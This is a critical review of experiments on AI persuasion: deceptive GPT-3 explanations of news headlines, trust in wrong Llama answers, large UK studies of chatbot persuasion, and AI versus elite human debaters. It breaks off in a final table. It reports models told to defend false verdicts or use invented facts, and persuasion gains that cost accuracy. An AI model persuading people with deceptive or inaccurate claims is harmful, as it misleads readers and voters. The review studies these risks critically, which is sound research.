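The results depend partly on what readers are asked to rate. They tend to rate easy text higher for clarity and trustworthiness, and difficult text higher for expertise and intelligence. A study that measures only perceived expertise could make difficult writing look more persuasive than it is.

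The effect of jargon also depends on how much the text explains. In the jargon experiments, difficult words made explanations more satisfying when readers had little else to judge, but replacing simpler words with difficult ones made a fuller explanation less satisfying. If that holds for chatbots, jargon should help most when an answer explains little, and do little for one that already gives its reasons.

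## Experiments on argument and evidence, including false explanations

The jargon experiments asked people to judge explanations of real phenomena, but a language model can also generate arguments that a false claim is true. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much such an explanation adds to the effect of a false verdict on people's beliefs. They call an explanation deceptive if it justifies a verdict that the researchers know to be wrong. "Deceptive" describes the text, not the model's aims, because the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-3 which verdict to defend.

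### A verdict with and without reasons

In the experiment, 589 participants from the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only the verdicts, while the other 300 also saw a short explanation.

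An earlier preprint by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, also covers 610 people who rated trivia statements. It reports 1,192 participants in total, although the two groups add up to 1,199.

GPT-3 wrote several explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers kept the most relevant and least repetitive ones, checked their facts and logic by hand, and dropped some to balance the set. That left 17 true and 11 false headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive texts didn't differ reliably in length, sentiment, grade level or subjectivity. Because the researchers selected the explanations, the results apply to GPT-3's better ones, which are also the ones a propagandist would choose.

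According to the paper, a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points beyond the wrong verdict alone, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72. Both figures are interaction terms from a regression, and they overstate how far the explanation moved people. Adding up the published coefficients gives the average belief in each condition:

| Headline | Right verdict | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict, explained |
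|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Explaining a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. The 0.32 compares what an explanation added to a wrong verdict with what it added to a right one:

(2.64 − 2.39) − (1.61 − 1.68) = 0.32

The same sum for true headlines gives −0.40, and −0.72 is the difference between −0.40 and 0.32. The paper tests these differences but doesn't separately test the quarter-point changes.

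Most of the effect came from the verdict itself. Without any explanation, people who saw a wrong verdict believed false headlines 0.71 points more, and true headlines 1.01 points less, than people who saw a right one. They still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but the extra quarter-points from adding an explanation to the wrong verdict were enough to make people believe the false headlines more.

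For trivia, a wrong verdict without an explanation moved people's beliefs by more than a point, and adding a deceptive explanation had no significant further effect on false statements (p = 0.94) or true ones (p = 0.19). Danry and colleagues suggest that people don't need reasons to accept a claim they have little stake in. They didn't test this, and trivia and headlines differ in many other ways.

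The main result agrees with the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which neutral explanations from GPT-4o also seemed to make people follow its wrong predictions more often. The two experiments used very different models and tasks, so this effect doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-3.

### Does deception persuade more than honesty?

Danry and colleagues make a stronger claim in both titles, that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones. They measured how far each person's rating moved, in either direction, after the explanation. Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.29 points more than honest ones for false headlines and 0.40 points more for true headlines. The researchers hadn't preregistered this comparison.

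The table with these results labels its columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", which contradicts the text. The text is probably right, because the columns have 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, which add up to the 6,000 that 300 people rating 20 headlines would produce. The split also matches the proportion of false and true headlines.

A bigger problem is that the honest explanations had less room to change people's beliefs. Most people already doubt a false headline, so an honest explanation can lower their belief in it only slightly, while a deceptive one can raise it by nearly the full length of the scale.

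The published figures are enough to estimate how much this matters. After an honest explanation of a false headline, the average belief was 1.61 and the average revision was 0.39, so the starting average was at most 2.00. After a deceptive explanation, the figures were 2.64 and 0.68, so the starting average was at least 1.96. If people started from the same average in both cases, as random assignment should ensure, it was about 1.98. By the same reasoning, the starting average for true headlines was about 3.27.

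| Headline | Explanation | Average revision | Distance to the end of the scale | Share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | 0.39 | 0.98 | 40% |
| False | Deceptive | 0.68 | 3.02 | 23% |
| True | Honest | 0.54 | 1.73 | 31% |
| True | Deceptive | 0.94 | 2.27 | 41% |

For false headlines, deceptive explanations have a larger effect than honest ones when measured in points, but a smaller effect when measured as a share of the possible change. For true headlines, deceptive explanations have the larger effect on both measures. Neither measure is obviously correct, but the claim is too strong for a title if it reverses for half the material depending on which measure is used.

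Part of the advantage of deceptive explanations over honest ones also has nothing to do with the explanations. If the people who saw only verdicts started from the same averages, wrong verdicts without explanations shifted their ratings of true headlines by 0.66 points, compared with 0.35 for right ones. That difference of 0.31 is most of the 0.40 difference between deceptive and honest explanations.

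Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is, but they didn't measure either. The honest explanations also weren't strong. For example, one rejected the claim that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize on the grounds that Barack Obama had won it in 2009.

### Logical validity

The argument about Obama is logically invalid because two people can win the same prize in different years. In the preprint's list of materials, half of the honest explanations and half of the deceptive ones are valid.

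An explanation can be valid without giving any evidence. One true headline reported that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force, and GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that the House had passed no such bill. This is valid because the headline must be false if the explanation is true, but it merely contradicts the headline. The deceptive explanation for the Fauci headline mentioned an honour for his research on HIV, which sounds more like evidence but doesn't establish that he won a Nobel Prize.

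For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were 0.23 points less persuasive than valid ones. The paper reports a difference of 0.35 points (p = 0.02), but this is again an interaction term, measured against the effect of validity in honest explanations. One sentence in the preprint reverses the direction of the result, which the 2025 paper corrects. For true headlines, the plain difference between invalid and valid deceptive explanations was only 0.02 points.

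Even 0.23 may overstate the role of logic. Only 11 headlines were false, and the list gives four of them valid deceptive explanations and seven invalid ones. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so validity varied with the subject. One headline with an invalid explanation claimed that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which would be hard to make believable with any argument.

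The sample size is also unclear. According to the text, this analysis used only the 6,000 ratings from people who saw explanations, but the table lists 11,780, the total for both groups. If the analysis did include people who saw only verdicts, the validity of explanations they never saw can't have influenced them, so some of the difference would have to come from the headlines.

A second analysis in the preprint measures how logical the deceptive explanations seemed, rather than whether they were valid. GPT-4 split each explanation into separate claims. For each claim, it estimated from 0 to 1 how likely people were to find it true and how likely they were to think it supported the verdict. Explanations with higher support scores did more to raise belief in false headlines (β = 1.26) and lower belief in true ones (β = −1.36). Both coefficients are for a change across the full scale, from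 no apparent support to complete support.

Apparent truth had no statistically reliable effect, but its coefficients were also large (0.81 and −0.79), so the experiment may have been too small to detect one. GPT-4's scores were also only estimates of what the public would think, and no readers checked them. Still, both this analysis and the one on validity suggest that people notice, at least roughly, whether a reason is relevant to the claim.

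That fits badly with the popular reading of Langer's photocopier experiment, and better with the lower ratings for circular explanations in the jargon experiments.

### Length and reading ease

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers, but extra length seems to have made GPT-3's deceptive explanations less persuasive. When an explanation argued that a true headline was false, each additional word was associated with 0.03 points more belief in the headline (p = 0.004). At that rate, 20 extra words would reduce the deception's effect by 0.6 points.

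Text that was easier to read was slightly more effective at lowering belief in true headlines. A 10-point increase in reading ease was associated with about 0.1 points less belief (p = 0.05). Neither length nor reading ease had a detectable relationship with belief in false headlines.

Danry and colleagues thought of this analysis after seeing the data, and the 2025 paper does not report the results. There were also only 17 texts for true headlines. Longer explanations may have given readers more to find fault with, or GPT-3 may have written more when the headline was hard to deny. Steyvers and colleagues tested length better because they asked for long and short versions of the same answer.

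### Readers who should have known better

People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, are usually better at recognising false news. In this experiment, they resisted wrong verdicts no better than anyone else, whether or not the verdicts came with explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a system presented as a fact-checker instead of thinking for themselves. However, the test had only three questions, so it was a crude measure.

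People who trusted AI more were more affected by wrong verdicts. Their trust didn't reliably change how much the explanation added.

In the 2025 paper, people who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines less than others did, but they lost most of this advantage when given a deceptive explanation. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated knowledge went with 0.05 points less belief in false headlines with a deceptive explanation, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 points less in the other conditions. According to the paper, these people might be *more* susceptible to deceptive explanations, but its table supports a weaker claim, because even with such explanations they were no more likely than others to believe the false headlines.

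These people may not have known much either. They rated their own knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and an explanation can make people feel they understand a subject, as it did in the jargon experiments.

### Trust in right and wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a newer model and longer explanations, and found that knowledge did help. Their 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each read 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and an explanation by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they based the rating on the explanation, their own knowledge, their view of AI, or something else.

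The main measure is what Fan and colleagues call the trust miscalibration gap. For a given question and style of explanation, it is:

gap = average trust with the wrong answer − average trust with the right answer

If readers' average trust rating is 4.9 for the explanation of a wrong answer and 4.4 for the explanation of the right one, the gap is +0.5, meaning that they trusted the wrong answer's explanation more. A gap of zero means that they trusted both equally, so their ratings don't indicate which answer is right.

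| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong, right answers) | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65%, 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20%, 25% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| View of AI | 14%, 11% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

The paper emphasises the top row, where trust was nearly the same for wrong and right answers. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25), but that alone doesn't prove that the two are equal. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 points more trust in wrong answers to 0.18 points more trust in right ones, so any real difference among these ratings is probably small.

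However, the top row leaves out many of the readers who noticed the mistake. Readers who recognise a wrong answer often give their own knowledge as the reason for their rating, which puts the rating in the second row. Those left in the top row are mostly people who couldn't tell, so it isn't surprising that they trusted right and wrong answers equally. Across all the ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so the overall gap is negative.

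Knowledge also protects people less clearly than it seems to. People who relied on what they knew rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 on average, hardly lower than people who relied on the explanation, but they trusted right answers much more. Because 4.47 is near the middle of the scale, the average could include both people who spotted the error and people who confidently believed it.

The experiment measured only trust. Participants didn't choose an answer themselves, and the paper's sample question is about how much they trust the *explanation*. Fan and colleagues treat the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but participants never had to rely on it.

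Before the experiment, the researchers also had smaller language models rate how convincing each explanation was, and discarded the lowest-scoring ones after checking them. This suits a study of deliberate attacks, because an attacker would do the same. But the results are a poor estimate of how people respond to a model's ordinary mistakes, because some of those come with explanations that reveal the error.

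### What expert-like text adds

The explanations varied in type of reasoning (seven kinds), evidence (three), tone (three) and layout (two), which makes 126 combinations.

Citing sources or statistics was the most dependable way to gain trust, and it worked better than offering no outside evidence in nearly every subject. In mathematics and logic, equations did about as well. A neutral tone generally beat both an empathetic and a flattering one, especially on technical subjects. These experiments tested flattery more directly than the tone experiments did, and the results suggest that open praise doesn't help an explanation of an exam answer. Analogies and lists of deciding factors gained trust in business, law and politics, but made little difference in biology or physics. Layout mattered mainly in mathematics, where visual emphasis helped.

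Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are most persuasive when the text resembles expert communication. Their ranking of the combinations supports this less well than the averages do. The two largest gaps, 0.91 and 0.86, came from explanations with citations and a neutral tone. But the neutral tone appears in six of the ten combinations with the largest gaps and in six of the ten with the smallest. Equations appear in five of the top ten and in all of the bottom ten. Only questions on mathematics and logic could have equations, so the ranking partly reflects differences between subject areas.

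It is also very noisy. The paper reports 5,659 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 for each combination. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, an average of 45 is uncertain by about half a point in either direction, and the right answers, with a third as many ratings, add to the uncertainty. The top of a list of 126 such averages will include several that rank high only by chance.

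The paper also describes the comparison inconsistently. It defines the gap against a right answer whose explanation has no special framing, but elsewhere says that both kinds of explanation used the same template. If the definition is accurate, a positive gap could mean that citations increase trust in any explanation, right or wrong.

### Hard questions

The clearest differences came from the questions. GPT-4o rated how difficult each one was.

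| Questions | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Readers trusted right answers far more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard questions (p = 0.009). If readers were only unable to tell the difference, they would have trusted both equally, so something must have made the wrong answers more attractive. Exam writers may have chosen wrong options that tempt people who half-know the subject. The filtering may also have removed more explanations for wrong answers than for right ones.

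Fan and colleagues explain the differences between subjects by contrasting fact-driven fields, where authoritative evidence works, with fields that depend on reasoning. But readers distrusted wrong answers most in politics and history, which doesn't fit this explanation because history questions are largely about facts. Familiarity may explain more, since far more people can object to a false claim about a famous war than to one about physiology.

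The finding on medicine is still worrying, because people ask chatbots medical questions when they can't judge the answers themselves. But it comes from exam questions that had no consequences for the reader, and the paper acknowledges that trained professionals may respond differently.

### Age, education and attitudes to AI

The paper lists younger people, less educated people and people who trust AI as the most vulnerable. Trust was only 0.14 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones among participants aged 18 to 24, but 0.60 lower among those aged 45 to 54. The drop was 0.19 among people without a bachelor's degree and 0.56 among those with one.

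Age and education are hard to separate here. Some participants came from a university, 84 of the 205 were under 25, and the largest educational group had "some college" or an associate degree. Many of the "less educated" participants may have been students who hadn't graduated yet. The oldest group had the largest drop but only five people.

Whether people who trusted AI seem vulnerable depends on the measure. Those with the strongest initial trust rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 and in right answers at 5.78. By the paper's formula, that gap of −1.17 (wrong minus right) makes them the most discerning group. Fan and colleagues call them vulnerable because their trust in wrong answers was still high, but it was only about 0.2 points above the overall average.

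Participants barely became more suspicious during the session, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Their trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 over the session, and whether the previous answer had been right made no difference to the next rating. The experiment apparently gave them no feedback, so they had little to learn from. The paper also reports that trust fell to about 2 after ten "detected" wrong answers in a row, but it counted a wrong answer as detected whenever the participant gave it a low rating. Someone who has just given ten low ratings will probably give another, whether or not they have detected anything.

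### Questions and logic checks as remedies

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they didn't teach participants any logic, and participants with higher reflection scores did no better.

The evidence for using questions is more direct. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), an earlier experiment by members of the same group, turned the information behind an AI's verdict into a question, so that readers had to work out the connection themselves. According to Danry and colleagues' summary, these readers were better at telling which statements were logically flawed than both people who had no help and people who read ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. The results for the two remedies in the jargon experiments, which also made readers do some of the work, are consistent with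 this.

Making people think before they see the AI's answer can also help. Danry and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthy food, which tested three ways of limiting access to the AI's recommendations. These limits reduced overreliance on the AI, but people found the task more demanding, a serious drawback for a product people use to save effort.

A dishonest system could also ask questions. Danry and colleagues warn that misleading questions might be harder to recognise as deception than misleading statements, because readers supply part of the reasoning, and that such questions can create false memories. None of the experiments here tested these effects.

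Fan and colleagues propose a system that would look up every figure and citation in an explanation and mark it as verified or unverifiable, or block explanations that it couldn't verify. The system would target the kind of evidence that earned the most trust in their experiment, but they haven't built or tested it.

Checking facts and checking logic would each miss errors that the other catches. GPT-3's verdict on the Florida House follows logically from its claim that the House had passed no police bill, so a reader would have to check the record to find that the claim is false. Its explanation for the Nobel headline cites Fauci's honours for his work on HIV. A fact-checker could confirm those honours, but a reader would still have to notice that they don't make him a Nobel laureate.

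## Large persuasion experiments and the role of information

The experiments so far mostly used short texts that people read once. In a conversation, a model can answer each objection with more facts, faster than anyone can type them. A chatbot might therefore persuade people through how it writes or through how much it tells them. Several large experiments provide evidence about which it is.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

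*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated how far they agreed with a political stance, from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the stance again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in average final rating between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not.

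Talking to a model changed people's views more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Most of the starting effects were between 7 and 11 points.

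| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not reliable) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
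| Information about the person | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference between them seems to come from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

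Personal information made little difference to persuasion. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions, age, gender, party and other details, both in prompts and during training, and no method added more than a point.

### Counting claims

The best evidence on how the models persuaded comes from their eight prompts, which the researchers assigned at random. A simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points. The information prompt, an instruction to use facts and evidence, produced 10.6. Two strategies well regarded by political scientists did worse than the simple instruction: appealing to the person's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which begins by drawing out the person's own views.

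GPT-4o counted the checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The correlation was strong (0.77), but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99). A prompt that asks for facts probably also changes the length and tone of the replies, so randomising the prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

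The reward model is harder to explain this way. With the open models, it added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims account for

1.15 × 0.30 = 0.35 points,

or about a seventh of the gain. Unless the first few claims in a conversation count for far more than later ones, the reward model was mostly selecting for something else, such as better claims or better wording. The study's overall estimate also leaves room for other causes. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions, although this rose to 75% among models that had their developers' own training.

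### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. These are the shares of accurate claims with and without the information prompt:

| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
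| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the older one. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2 points. Further training on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 5 points but did not make them reliably more persuasive.

In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective model, prompt and training produces a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect is 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. They therefore included more accurate claims (about 16, compared with 5) as well as more inaccurate ones (about 7, compared with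 1).

These figures depend on an automated fact-checker. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84), but that comparison covered only messages from the older GPT-4o, so the agreement may be weaker for the models that made the most doubtful claims.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of asking for so many facts, since a model that has to give 25 facts about a narrow policy could run out of accurate ones. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Across conditions, more inaccurate claims didn't predict greater persuasion in an analysis that controlled for the total number of claims.

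The researchers also tested directly whether lying helps, by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It became 0.7 points less persuasive, which wasn't a reliable difference. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups read almost equally accurate material and the test can't show much about the effect of lying.

### Debating champions and canvassers

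If the volume of information persuades, a model should out-persuade even very skilled people when both have to type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy stances. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all with the information prompt from the earlier study.

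The human persuaders had many more advantages than in most such comparisons. One group consisted of the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues for every human group, and the most persuasive debater won £1,000.

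| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

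The effects are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Debaters became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which wasn't statistically significant. The table's two figures for the AI's lead over debaters aren't directly comparable. The 4.6-point lead before coaching comes from an analysis that pools the first three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead afterwards comes from comparing debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the second way, the lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1,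 and about half of that drop came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

### An AI at human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The second experiment also tested a version of the AI that waited 92 seconds on average and wrote replies of about 55 words. It was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

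Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from providing more information. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It also lowered people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. The number of claims was also more strongly related to persuasion than the number of words in a model that included both.

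The restriction changed speed, length and content together, though, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A 55-word message may also look like a weaker argument regardless of its content.

The number of claims doesn't explain very well why coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12, in longer conversations, and was no more persuasive. An analysis that included the restricted AI and adjusted for the number of claims also hinted that people were more persuasive than AI, by 1.4 points (p = 0.07). Skilled people may choose better claims, or may gain something from how they talk to a stranger.

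Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead. In the quiz experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that Claude beat people partly because it expressed more conviction. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers and boosters than people did. It also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all three left its lead intact.

### Donations, and the months afterwards

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

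Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is well established (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The paper's claim that Claude was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

This result gives the information account only limited support. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire. The gaps were largest for helping people plan how to act and building their commitment, and smaller for information about what a donation achieves. People who felt convinced may have rated everything higher. Earlier work by members of the same group also found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

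Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the issues again, usually ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

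### Chatbots without facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to chatbots that supported a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada, where more than 1,500 voters took part, the effect was nearly three times as strong, but it fell by more than half when the chatbot couldn't cite facts and data.

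The results for vote choice are more mixed. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them. That instruction made no reliable difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either main candidate in the first round of the Polish election. Lin and colleagues hadn't planned some of these analyses in advance, and they could have missed smaller differences.

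Less accurate chatbots were not obviously less persuasive. In all three countries, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to the Lin and colleagues abstract. Yet in Canada, the chatbot supporting Poilievre moved vote choice by 9.8 points relative to its rival, and the one supporting Carney by 8.4. The comparison is rough because the candidates differed in much more than their chatbots' accuracy. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which leaves its effect in a real campaign unclear (Nature Asia, 2025).

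### Why earlier comparisons disagree

Personalisation looked much more powerful in an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Their working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than people who debated a human. If the chance of moving towards a human opponent's side were 50%, the chance with GPT-4 would be about 64%. Without personal details, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

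These results don't establish how much the details added, because they compare both versions of GPT-4 with humans, not with each other. The later UK experiments, which had far more participants, made that direct comparison and found a gain of less than half a point.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* reviewed the published version of the study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, among studies in which models typically wrote more analytically than people, who wrote more vividly. But an analytical style can't easily explain why GPT-4 had a reliable lead only when it had information about its opponent, and Salvi and colleagues emphasise personalisation in their conclusions.

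The meta-analysis pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was near zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). About three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before any of the large experiments above appeared.

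The format of the studies may explain part of this variation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and in five of those the message had fewer than 200 words. A model limited to 200 words has little room to give readers more information than a human writer does. That would fit with coached debaters tying with the restricted AI, and with people and Claude 3 Opus getting similar results when both wrote about 250 words.

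*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* can't confirm this explanation. Its combined analysis did favour conversations, but it also made GPT-3 models look more persuasive than GPT-4 models. With five predictors and 12 results, such estimates can easily reflect noise. The paper also counts five comparisons as conversations when describing the studies, but four when analysing format.

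### Information, or the look of it

The evidence that information makes AI persuasive is strong because it comes from such different methods. Asking models for facts increased persuasion, forbidding facts reduced it in Canada, and limiting the AI's output removed its lead. The effect doesn't appear to depend on people's attitudes to machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, describing the AI as a human expert or making it sound more human didn't detectably weaken the effect. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims also predicted how persuasive humans were, although *Science News* contrasts chatbots with human persuaders, whose lists of facts rarely change minds.

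There is also a simple way in which more claims could persuade without any trick. People differ in which considerations matter to them, and a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on one. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being one that moves a particular reader. The chance of making at least one such claim is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

where n is the number of claims. That gives 23% for 5 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. Later claims add less than earlier ones, because more of the readers have already heard something that moves them.

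The main objection is that people rarely check claims in the middle of a conversation. Each reply from the unrestricted AI had nearly 300 words and five or six checkable claims. Someone who can't assess them all may just conclude from the number of arguments that the AI knows the subject. In the terms of the Elaboration Likelihood Model, that number would be acting as a peripheral cue.

People in the 2026 experiments were bad at spotting errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. Longer explanations had similarly given participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study unwarranted confidence.

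People's impressions of the source can also affect persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which hesitations and disclaimers made people trust a model less and made its messages less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased.

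However, people can fail to notice that a claim is false and still respond to what it says. Someone who hears an invented crime statistic, believes it and changes their mind about policing has responded to its content. Both accounts therefore predict that false claims will persuade about as well as true ones when nobody can tell them apart.

How quickly the effects faded doesn't settle the matter either, although opinions formed from cues should fade faster. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders (14% against 5%), the opposite of what they would expect if its rapid messages had merely overwhelmed people. But both groups lost most of their effect, and the human estimate is too imprecise for a good comparison.

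### How to separate them

An experiment could separate the two accounts by using messages written in advance and varying the number, truth and presentation of their claims independently. For example, an argument for lower speed limits in towns could make 4 or 12 relevant claims, either true or false, in plain or expert-sounding language. The eight resulting versions should all be the same length, with repetition filling out those that make only 4 claims.

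A ninth version would make 4 relevant claims and 8 precise but irrelevant ones, such as how many road signs the country has. It would look as well informed as the version with 12 relevant claims, but would give readers no more reason to agree than the 4 relevant claims alone.

| Comparison | If content persuades | If looking informed persuades |
|---|---|---|
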